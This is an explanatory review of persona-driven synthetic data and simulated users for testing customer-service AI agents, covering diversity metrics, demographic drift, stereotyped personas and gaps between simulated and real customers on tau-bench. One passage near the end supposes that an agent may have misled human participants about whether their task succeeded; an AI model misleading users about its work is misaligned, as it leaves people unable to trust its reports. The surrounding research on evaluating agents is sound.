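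The bank could do the same by generating Derek's message without a score and having several raters score it, but it would lose control over the mix of scores. A reasonable compromise is to request a score, as the Chiron pipeline does, and then replace it with the raters' score. The bank has no anchor for these scores until it has scored some real messages.

Keeping only messages on which the raters agree removes borderline cases, which are common in real traffic, and makes the remaining data too clear-cut. An alternative is to use the raters' split as the label. If four raters give a message a 4 and two give it a 5, the agent can train on probabilities of 67% for a 4 and 33% for a 5.

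## How diverse and how representative is the data that personas produce?

A dataset can have a correct label on every message and still describe only a few kinds of customer. Papers on synthetic data often call a dataset "diverse" without distinguishing variety in how the texts are worded from variety in how the people in them act. Neither kind of variety guarantees that the dataset is representative, meaning that its mix of people and behaviours matches a real population.

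For example, suppose the bank's dispute form asks for a code that never arrives. Of the real customers who write in, 60% want to try again, 30% ask for a member of staff and 10% say they'll leave it. Here are three invented sets of 90 synthetic messages:

| Set | Try again | Ask for staff | Leave it | Different wordings | Messages to change to match real customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 63 |
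| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 24 |
| C | 54 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Set A has the most varied wording, but every customer in it does the same thing. Set C matches the real customers' mix of behaviours exactly, though it uses only three stock sentences. Set B spreads the behaviours more evenly than C, which makes it more diverse but less representative.

### Measures of variety

The simplest measures of diversity count repeated words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. "My card was stolen" and "My card was declined" contain six word pairs, four of them different. Their distinct-2 is therefore 0.67. Self-BLEU measures how much each text's word sequences overlap with those of the other texts, so a lower value means more variety.

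The compression ratio is a dataset's file size divided by its size after compression. Compression programs store a repeated passage once and then refer back to it, so repetitive text shrinks more. If 100 kilobytes of messages shrink to 40, the ratio is 2.5, and if they shrink to 25, it is 4. Here too, a lower ratio means more varied text.

Two messages can share few words and mean the same thing, so other measures use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector $v_i$. The average similarity of $n$ texts is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs:

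$$\text{APS} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

The Vendi score also uses similarities between texts, but expresses the result as the number of completely different texts that would be equally varied.

Differences on one diversity measure can't be compared with differences on another. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares its own data for tool-using agents with an established benchmark. Its data has a 28% higher Vendi score and is 1% higher on a measure called semantic spread.

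Text length can also distort a comparison. The *PersonaHate* pipeline for synthetic hate speech produced 25,129 different words in 5,000 texts, against 13,593 in 5,000 texts from an earlier dataset. But its distinct-1 was only 15% higher, at 0.085 against 0.074. Dividing each vocabulary by its distinct-1 gives the total number of words, which works out to about 59 per text for PersonaHate and 37 for the older set. Longer texts raise the vocabulary count because they have more room for new words, but they lower distinct-1 because they repeat common words more. A fair comparison would cut both sets to the same number of words.

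### Random attributes before personas

Researchers were varying prompts at random before large persona collections existed. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrPrompt, a method for generating synthetic texts to train topic classifiers. The usual prompt named only the topic, such as "federal budget". AttrPrompt adds a subtopic, a length, a writing style and a location, each drawn at random from a list. People chose the best of ChatGPT's suggestions for the lists.

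Of the news articles that the simple prompt produced, 68% were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa, according to a location classifier that Yu and colleagues trained. AttrPrompt spread the locations much more evenly. But the real articles came from *The New York Times* and were also mostly about North America, so AttrPrompt made the data more diverse and less representative. Even so, classifiers trained on AttrPrompt's data assigned 81.3% of real articles to the right topic, compared with 75.5% for the simple prompt's data and 83.8% for real data. The wrong mix of locations did little harm because these classifiers had to predict topics, not locations.

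Yu and colleagues also tested whether the randomness mattered. Accuracy usually fell when they fixed one attribute at a single value and varied the rest. A fixed prompt combining the best value of each attribute did clearly worse than random combinations.

Their similarity figures show why variety should be measured within each topic or scenario:

| Average similarity | Real texts | Simple prompt | Random attributes |
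|---|---|---|---|
| News, same topic | 0.358 | 0.568 | 0.474 |
| News, all pairs | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.182 |
| Reddit, same topic | 0.261 | 0.818 | 0.474 |
| Reddit, all pairs | 0.054 | 0.201 | 0.122 |

Random attributes made texts on the same topic less alike in both collections. But over all pairs of news articles, they made the texts more alike, perhaps because articles on different topics now shared the same few styles and locations. Most pairs come from different topics, so the overall average doesn't show the improvement within topics. The bank would have the same problem if it took one average over disputed charges and lost cards.

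AttrPrompt varies the subject and form of a text more than it varies the writer. Its subtopics are closer to what this field now calls scenarios, so its success doesn't show that personas would also work.

### What a more detailed persona adds

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) took 100 human-written creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from Persona Hub, a collection inferred from web text. A typical persona is a PR manager who knows about publicity strategy and press releases for influencers. They also made a coarse version of each persona by keeping only the opening phrase, such as "a PR manager". They then had two large models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, answer the prompts with no persona, with the coarse persona and with the full one.

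For each measurement, they took one response to each of the 100 prompts and gave every prompt a different persona. They repeated this with 100 random pairings for most measures and averaged the results. Because the measures depend on length, they also ran a version that limited each response to roughly the length of a human answer to the same prompt. Those results were:

| Writer | Persona | Compression ratio | Same, for grammar | n-gram diversity | Similarity of meaning |
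|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| Llama | None | 2.57 | 5.16 | 3.08 | 0.55 |
| Llama | Coarse | 2.51 | 5.06 | 3.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama | Full | 2.51 | 5.04 | 3.08 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | None | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | Coarse | 2.24 | 4.78 | 3.37 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | Full | 2.20 | 4.71 | 3.38 | 0.55 |

The grammar column shows how much the text compresses after each word is replaced with its part of speech, which reveals repeated sentence patterns. The n-gram diversity score extends distinct-1 to longer sequences and is the only column where a higher number means more varied text.

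Personas made the wording somewhat more varied, mainly for DeepSeek. Most of the gain came from the coarse persona, and the detail about press releases and influencers added very little. Neither coarse nor full personas made the responses less similar in meaning. Kambhatla and colleagues compared DeepSeek's responses to the same prompt from a coarse persona and its full version, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.79.

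A length limit lowered the compression ratio of Llama's text more than a persona did (a lower ratio means more varied wording). The ratio was 2.77 with neither, 2.71 with a full persona and 2.57 with the length limit alone, though some of the drop from the length limit probably comes from the measure's dependence on length. With a persona, DeepSeek's wording was more varied than people's on all three wording measures, so a low compression ratio doesn't mean that text resembles what people write.

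The coarse and full personas' responses were more alike when the prompt was longer (a correlation of 0.36). Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. This matters for the bank because its prompts also contain a scenario, a target score and a list of forbidden words.

However, the experiment may understate how much personas increase diversity. Each set of 100 responses answered 100 different prompts, so even the set without personas was varied. A bank that wants 200 messages about disputed charges would send nearly the same prompt 200 times, and without personas the model would probably repeat itself far more. Testing this would require many responses to each prompt without a persona, but Kambhatla and colleagues collected only one.

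They also compared two sets of instructions that models wrote from Persona Hub personas with two sets written by people. The synthetic sets were less varied on all five measures, with compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20 against 2.47 and 2.58 for the human sets. Personas therefore don't bring synthetic instructions up to the variety of human ones, but the sets differ in too many ways to isolate the personas' effect.

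Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, the study of shop searches, adding only a persona changed distinct-2 by at most 0.003, while instructions about the query's syntax had a much larger effect. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), personas increased the variety of harmful comments on discussion threads for every generator tested. Part of GPT-4o's gain came from avoiding the repetitive refusals it gave without a persona.

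Diversity of wording can fall while diversity of meaning rises. *DALDALL* (2026) used personas to write extra search queries for legal documents. As the number of personas rose from three to ten, the queries shared more wording, which Self-BLEU measures, but became less similar in meaning, so a developer using Self-BLEU alone would have chosen three personas.

Some of a persona's effect could come from making the prompt longer. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) includes a control for this that replaces the persona's content words with invented words. It also chooses its five personas by maximising the smallest distance between any two, instead of drawing them at random.

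### Whether different personas behave differently

Variety of behaviour is harder to measure in free text, so researchers often have personas choose from fixed answers. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) had simulated people rate photographs of city scenes on a five-point scale from negative to positive. They combined two genders, two income levels, two political orientations and three personalities into 24 personas. Each persona had 50 agents, and each of the 1,200 agents rated 50 photographs.

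In the median case, 98% of agents with the same persona gave a photograph the same rating. Such high agreement is to be expected, because the model's temperature was 0.1, which leaves almost no randomness. The 1,200 agents were therefore close to 24 agents copied 50 times, and more copies would have added little.

The 24 personas also differed little from one another. The choice of persona accounted for about 0.8% of the variation in ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, low-income personas averaged −0.32 and high-income personas −0.04. Progressives and conservatives differed by 0.10, and men and women did not differ at all. With nearly 60,000 ratings, even the political difference was statistically significant, though it was too small to matter.

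Small differences may be accurate, since men and women may well agree about photographs of streets, but da Silva and colleagues didn't compare the personas with human ratings by group. They did find that the personas gave one of the two extreme ratings 78% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Without a persona, the same model did so 65–66% of the time and gave neutral ratings about as often as people did. It also matched human ratings better, with an F1 of 0.43 on the five-point scale against 0.31 with personas. Only 36 photographs had enough human agreement for that comparison, and the study used one small model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

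These personas were lists of labels such as "Gender: Male; Economic status: Low income", which left the model to work out how such a person would react. PayPal's prompts described behaviour directly, such as making mistakes or being blunt, and the agent's success varied much more between profiles, though differences in scenario may explain part of that. A developer who needs impatient customers should therefore specify impatience in the prompt rather than rely on the model to infer it from age and income.

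### Evolving the program that writes personas

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, treat variety of behaviour as something to optimise. Their team, at Google DeepMind, starts from a short description, such as users of food delivery apps in London, and wants a set of personas who answer questions about it as differently as possible. Instead of improving the personas one by one, they improve the program that writes them:

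1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 50 questionnaires on subjects from gig work to Viking warriors. Each measures two or three "axes", such as trust in institutions, with several questions per axis.
2. A program asks a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, for 25 personas. It first decides roughly where each person falls on the axes, then expands each into a full description.
3. Gemma answers the questionnaire as each persona. Averaging the answers on each axis turns the persona into a point in two or three dimensions.
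4. Six measures score how well the 25 points fill the space.
5. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite code, changes the program and keeps the versions that score best. It repeats this for 500 rounds.

The six measures are:

- **Coverage:** the share of 10,000 random points that lie within a set distance of some persona. Paglieri and colleagues choose the distance so that an evenly spread set of the same size would cover 99%.
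- **Convex hull volume:** the volume of the smallest convex shape containing all the personas.
- **Mean distance:** the average distance between two personas.
- **Minimum distance:** the distance between the closest two.
- **Dispersion:** the radius of the largest empty region, which should be small.
- **KL divergence:** how far the distribution of personas is from an even spread, which should also be small.

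Each measure can be misleading alone. For example, if four personas lie on a single axis from 1 to 5, with two at each end, the mean distance is 2.67. Spacing them evenly from 1 to 5 covers the axis better but lowers the mean distance to 2.22. The improvement does appear in the minimum distance, which rises from 0 to 1.33, and in the radius of the largest gap, which falls from 2 to 0.67. The hull, which on one axis is just the range, is 4 in both cases.

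On ten new questionnaires, the best evolved program covered 82% of the space, compared with 73% for personas from NVIDIA's census-based collection and 65% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had improved for diversity. The evolved program was still ahead with 100 personas instead of 25. However, the size of its lead over NVIDIA's personas is doubtful. The reported mean distance between NVIDIA's personas falls from 2.56 with 25 personas to 0.90 with 100, but the average distance between randomly drawn personas shouldn't depend much on how many are drawn.

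All six measures use only positions on the chosen axes, so they don't capture wording or any difference that the questionnaire doesn't cover. If the bank's axes were patience and trust, a set could score perfectly even if every customer disputed the same £240 charge. The measures also give higher scores to an even spread, although real people are rarely distributed evenly.

An evolved persona's description can also state the score that the questionnaire is meant to measure. One persona, a former electrician, describes his "AGI Threat Appraisal" as "sky-high at 0.91", and the questionnaire measures that same axis. Part of the measured variety therefore shows only that the model can read a number and answer accordingly. NVIDIA's personas are at a disadvantage because they contain no such numbers for these subjects.

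Paglieri and colleagues also tested personas outside questionnaires, by having them tell jokes and argue after a car crash. The evolved personas produced more varied texts, as measured by embeddings. Personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. This is better evidence of varied behaviour than questionnaire answers, although Paglieri and colleagues note that embeddings are noisy and mix meaning with style.

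Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people's answers to a Big Five personality test. The evolved personas covered 63% of the human range, compared with 52% for NVIDIA's, and their distribution was closer to the human one. They conclude that aiming for wide coverage can also make a population more realistic. That is plausible when the personas would otherwise mostly be agreeable people. But the human answers came from online personality tests, whose takers may differ from the general population, and a match on five traits doesn't show whether the personas also match people in income, age or how they deal with a bank.

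### Whom the personas resemble

Personas can also make a simulated population less like the real one, depending on how much of each persona a language model wrote. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* tests this with four kinds of persona. The first has only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data that record these attributes jointly. In the second, a model adds facts such as income and education from fixed lists. In the third, it also adds subjective details such as political views and leisure preferences. In the fourth, it writes a free-form description from the census facts. The researchers generated about a million personas with six open models and simulated their votes in US presidential elections.

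Each simulation's score is 1 minus the gap between simulated and real vote shares. If a candidate gets 58% in the simulation and 48% in reality, the score is 0.90. The plainest personas came closest to the real results. The more the model wrote, the more the votes shifted towards the Democrats, and in one 2024 simulation the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same shift, even though the models had probably seen the real results in training.

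The drift also appeared outside elections. Personas with more model-written content were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheap one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no real people's answers to compare with these choices, but they also used 500 questions from American opinion surveys, and the kind of persona again affected how closely the answers matched those of real people.

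A possible cause is that the descriptions became more positive as the model wrote more. They often included words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and little about hardship. The direction of the lean depends on the model, however, and Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right. The bank risks generating cheerful customers with few debts or grievances, who would be easier to serve than its real ones.

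A model's choices are even more visible when it has to invent the demographics. In *The Personality Trap*, five models received the same 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and described a person to fit each one. The table below gives percentages averaged over repeated runs. "Psychoticism" is the questionnaire's name for a trait linked to aggression and antisocial behaviour. The last column shows the results when the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible psychoticism score.

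| Model | Female | White | Conservative | Non-binary | Non-binary, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 99 | 0.1 | 29 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 89 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 62 | 0.6 | 3 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 99 | 43 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The personas' average age was between 28 and 32, and most lived in large American cities and worked in fields such as technology, finance or design. None was Muslim or Jewish. Three of the five models produced mostly centrist personas. The other two produced many conservatives, but their personas leaned progressive overall or were nearly evenly split. These are older models, and newer ones may differ.

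Since all five models read the same answers, the questionnaires can't explain why one population is 91% female and another entirely male. A personality test contains almost no information about race, so the model has to guess. If 60% of a population is white and the model always picks the most likely value, all of its personas will be white. Rerunning the models doesn't help, because the results barely changed from run to run. Drawing demographics from a table with code, as NVIDIA's pipeline does, avoids this problem.

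The last column is more worrying because two models made nearly everyone with a high psychoticism score non-binary, and the researchers know of no evidence linking the two. An agent trained or tested on such personas could learn to associate a minority with antisocial behaviour. The result also shows that a model asked for an extreme user may fill in the rest of the person with a stereotype.

Whether a set of personas is representative depends on the population it is supposed to represent, and many researchers don't specify one. In *Whose Personae?* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on synthetic personas from leading AI conferences. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. In 60%, the setting was entirely artificial and unlike how people use language models. In the checklist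 they propose, researchers name the task and the target population before choosing attributes.

### Replacing demographics with personality and life stories

The election experiment changes both the amount of detail and who supplies it. Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) used details from real people in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*. For their SCOPE project, 124 Americans spent two hours answering 141 questions about their background, personality, values, habits and life story. Models then received some of each person's answers and predicted other answers from the same person.

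Venkit and colleagues report how well the pattern of predicted answers correlated with the person's own, and how many answers matched exactly. They also measured whether the personas exaggerated demographic differences. For every pair of participants, they calculated how similar the two were demographically and how similar their answers were. The correlation between these similarities was only 0.132, so demographics explained less than 2% of the variation in how alike two people's answers were. They then calculated the same correlation $r_{\text{AI}}$ for the simulated answers:

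$$\text{Bias} = 100\% \times \frac{r_{\text{AI}} - r_{\text{human}}}{r_{\text{human}}}$$

A positive value means that the personas exaggerate demographic differences, and a negative value means that they understate them. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| The persona contains | Correlation | Exact matches | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.448 | 20.5% | – |
| Demographics | 0.624 | 35.1% | +101% |
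| Demographics and life story | 0.642 | 37.7% | +8% |
| Demographics and personality | 0.656 | 38.6% | +76% |
| All of these and social habits | 0.667 | 39.7% | −6% |
| Personality and life story only | 0.658 | 39.7% | −56% |

When personas contained only demographics, the correlation between demographic similarity and answer similarity was about twice as strong in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Personas without demographics predicted answers as well as the fullest personas did. Venkit and colleagues sometimes describe the personas without demographics as based on "values", but they reserved the questions about values for testing. The comparison may even favour the fullest personas, because questions about social habits appear in both the persona and the test.

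Venkit and colleagues describe the personas without demographics as the least biased, but zero is the human level in their formula, and −56% is much further from zero than −6%. These personas remove more than half of a real but weak pattern. They are a reasonable choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid stereotypes, but not for one who needs to know whether an agent serves older customers worse.

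It is also odd that demographics help so much when they explain so little about people. Perhaps any persona, even one that describes the wrong person, makes the model answer more like a survey participant. Replacing each participant's demographics in the prompt with someone else's would show how much of the gain depends on the right ones.

On 441 questions from a collection of social surveys, the fullest SCOPE personas chose the most common human answer 58% of the time, compared with 50% for NVIDIA's personas. Adding SCOPE's kinds of detail to NVIDIA's personas raised their score to 53%. But a set of personas that all gave the most common answer to every question would score 100% and have no variety, so the result doesn't show that the mix of answers matched the human one.

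### When a test needs coverage instead

Paglieri and colleagues argue that proportional representation is the wrong goal for a stress test, because an agent's worst failures often involve unusual users and a representative sample contains hardly any such users. If 2% of the bank's customers are confused by any request for a code, a random sample of 100 customers has a 13% chance of including none of them. A set designed to cover the whole range of customers will include them.

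The argument holds when the aim is to discover failures. If a confused customer can make the agent send money to the wrong account, the bank should fix this no matter how rare such customers are. The argument is strongest for deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the unusual behaviour, so its frequency among ordinary customers is irrelevant.

A test that overrepresents a rare group of customers can give a misleading overall success rate and rank agents in the wrong order by average score. Suppose 2% of a bank's customers are confused, and agent A fails 60% of them and 5% of the others, while agent B fails 20% and 10%. On a test with equal numbers of both groups, A fails 32.5% of the time and B fails 15%, so B looks much better. Among real customers, A fails 6.1% of the time and B fails 10.2%. The bank might still prefer B because it treats confused customers better, but it should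 make that choice knowing that B fails more customers overall.

Paglieri and colleagues reply that one can always resample a wide-ranging set to match a real population. As with scenarios, this works if the bank knows how common each group is and can tell which group each persona belongs to. The personas in each group must also behave like its real members. An extreme persona built from a stereotype does not, and resampling would only make the stereotype as common in the data as the group is in the population. Resampling also can't add people who are missing from the set, such as Muslim customers in the populations that the five models invented.

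## Do persona-driven simulated users behave like real users?

A simulated customer with a detailed persona and a realistic problem can still talk to an agent in ways that real customers don't. To check for this, researchers have to compare how people and simulated users bring the same problems to the same agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) both report this comparison, using a benchmark called τ-bench.

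### How τ-bench works

τ-bench, which came out in 2024, tests customer-service agents on 165 tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer. Its prompt says who the customer is, what they want and sometimes what they are like. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also backlit and full-size, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. The prompt adds that he is detail-oriented.

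The agent doesn't see this prompt. It has the shop's policy, tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and whatever the customer tells it. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer was supposed to learn. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

The check takes little work because nobody has to read the transcripts. But the result depends on the customer as well as the agent. If the customer forgets to mention the thermostat, the database ends up wrong even though the agent did everything it was asked to do.

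### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States, who read the task instructions, played the role and then filled in a survey about the agent. Three people did each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

They compared the customers' behaviour on four dimensions:

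- **Communication style:** for example, how long and how polite the messages are.
- **Information pattern:** how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often the customer hedges, asks questions or challenges the agent.
- **Error reaction:** how often the customer sounds frustrated, makes accusations or tries another approach.

Each dimension averages several measures, such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite word. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

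$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

A measure scores 100 when its value is the same for GPT-4o and for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, giving a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, giving a score of 7.

Two more components cover results and opinions. For results, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five difficulty levels and find the gap at each level between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, is the expected calibration error (ECE). For opinions, they have models fill in the survey and measure how far the answers are from people's. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six components:

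$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

Here $D_1$ to $D_4$ are the behavioural dimensions and Eval is the survey score. These are some of the results:

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Survey | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
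| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, at 76.0. The widest gap is in style, where no simulator scored above 60.8.

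The index heavily penalises differences in rare behaviour. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so it scored 0 on that measure. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifying details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people, and scored 70. Yet giving the agent nearly twice as many details probably changes the conversation more than never asking for clarification.

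### How the conversations differ

The clearest difference is in how much information users volunteer. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if available, the order number. A human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in a full sentence and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

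Simulated customers also tend to go along with the agent's mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, a person answered "Wrong reservation" and later repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, said it didn't know which booking was right, and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

The evidence on frustration is weaker than these examples suggest. Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that simulators "lack realistic frustration", but in the 50-task comparison, people and GPT-5-mini both used words expressing frustration in 1.3% of their messages. They also measure reactions to errors by searching all of a customer's messages for certain words, whether or not the agent has just made an error. In the conclusion of the latest version, they claim only that simulated users push back less often when a conversation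 goes wrong.

Models rated the experience more favorably than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had just had, its scores averaged 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human. It rated the agent's task completion slightly lower than people did.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how generous feedback can hide a difference between agents. A simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and the other wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

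That study used recorded sessions in which people built apps, documents and designs with an agent, so the differences also appear outside customer service. One recent simulator, based on GPT-5.6 Terra, put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users. Real users described the problem and left the diagnosis to the agent, while the simulator told the agent which line to fix. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), where users carry out tasks in interactive worlds with an assistant, simulated users spoke much more often than people, who mostly worked in silence.

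### More capable models aren't reliably better

Newer OpenAI models mostly had higher User-Sim scores, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's scores fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Some newer or larger models may score lower because developers train them to be clear, polite and helpful, unlike a customer who types three words.

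In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that bigger and newer models were not reliably better at simulating people. They gave twelve models personas and tried to reproduce 30 results from studies of people, such as the finding that people disclose more on a casual-looking website than on a formal one. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

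These scores need careful interpretation because, on the behaviour tests, a simulation gets 50 even if the website's design has no effect. Under the formula printed in the paper, a score above 95 requires the behaviour to be at least 63 times as common in one condition as in the other, even if the effect in real people was small. A high score can therefore mean that the simulated people overreacted.

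### Faults that the scores miss

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether measures of realism detect obvious faults. They had a simulated user replay recorded sessions, once normally and once with a deliberate fault, such as approving broken work. They then scored how well each measure separated groups of normal conversations from groups of faulty ones, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index could barely tell faulty conversations from the others. Even when every conversation in the faulty group had the fault, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.61 for each of the five faults tested this way. One of those faults was revealing all the requirements at the start, which the index is supposed to measure. But the index was designed for customer service, and its word lists may be a poor fit for software projects.

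The team's set of measures detected all ten faults in the study, but the team designed both the faults and the measures, and a fault counted as detected if it showed up on any one measure. The comparisons of whole groups couldn't detect simulated users who stopped too early. The normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones, so cutting their conversations short made the group look more human.

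### Participants in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues studied which real users the simulated customers resemble. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant did four of 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

Before involving people, they tested how much the choice of simulator affects the agent's success rate. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed only the simulated customer could therefore report an improvement of nearly nine percentage points.

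To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then took three tasks at each success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. This fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%, but the gap between simulated and real success averaged 15.1 points across the six difficulty levels. On the tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of these participants. On the tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0%.

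The match was worse for some groups than for others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Average gap from simulation (ECE) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American English speakers. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second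 figure comes from only 22 people.

The differences between countries are less certain. Each group had only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of about 5 points by chance. A difference of two or three points between Kenya and Nigeria means little, but all five gaps are well above 5 points.

### Is a simulated customer an "easy mode"?

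Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. This seems to conflict with Seshadri and colleagues' finding that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks.

Part of that underestimate comes from sorting the tasks by their results with the simulator. A task that the agent solves 30% of the time with a simulated customer has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row and being placed in the "0%" group. If all true success rates were equally common, tasks that failed five out of five times would succeed about 14% of the time in further runs with the same simulator. So roughly half of the gap between 0% and 30.8% could appear even if the simulator matched people perfectly. Sorting can't explain the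 overestimate on moderate tasks, where the agent would succeed about 57% of the time in further simulated runs but succeeded 39% of the time with people. However, each level had three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of that overestimate.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Simulated customers make the agent look better on average, but some tasks are harder with them, perhaps because a model misreads an instruction the same way every time, while people's mistakes vary. The average difference also depends on which people are tested. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent's success rate was 50.6%, almost the same as the 50% with simulated customers.

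A harder problem is that the human participants were also playing customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and judged that the customer alone caused the failure in 62% of those with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some participants may have misread their instructions. Real customers may explain a problem badly, but they have no instructions to misread. If people made more such mistakes than models did, simulated customers would look "easy" partly because they follow a script better.

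The survey results fit this explanation. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check, the human participant thought the task had succeeded, as one would expect if participants had asked for the wrong thing and the agent had done it. However, participants couldn't see the database, so the agent may have misled some of them. Zhou and colleagues used a model to screen out poor role-playing, but in a trial it passed 2 of the 11 conversations that one of the researchers had failed. Settling the question would require testing the agent on customers with problems of their own.

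### Asking for more human behaviour

One possible remedy is to describe real customers' habits in the persona. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a new prompt that asked the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Share of messages, except where noted | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
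|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Frustrated | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
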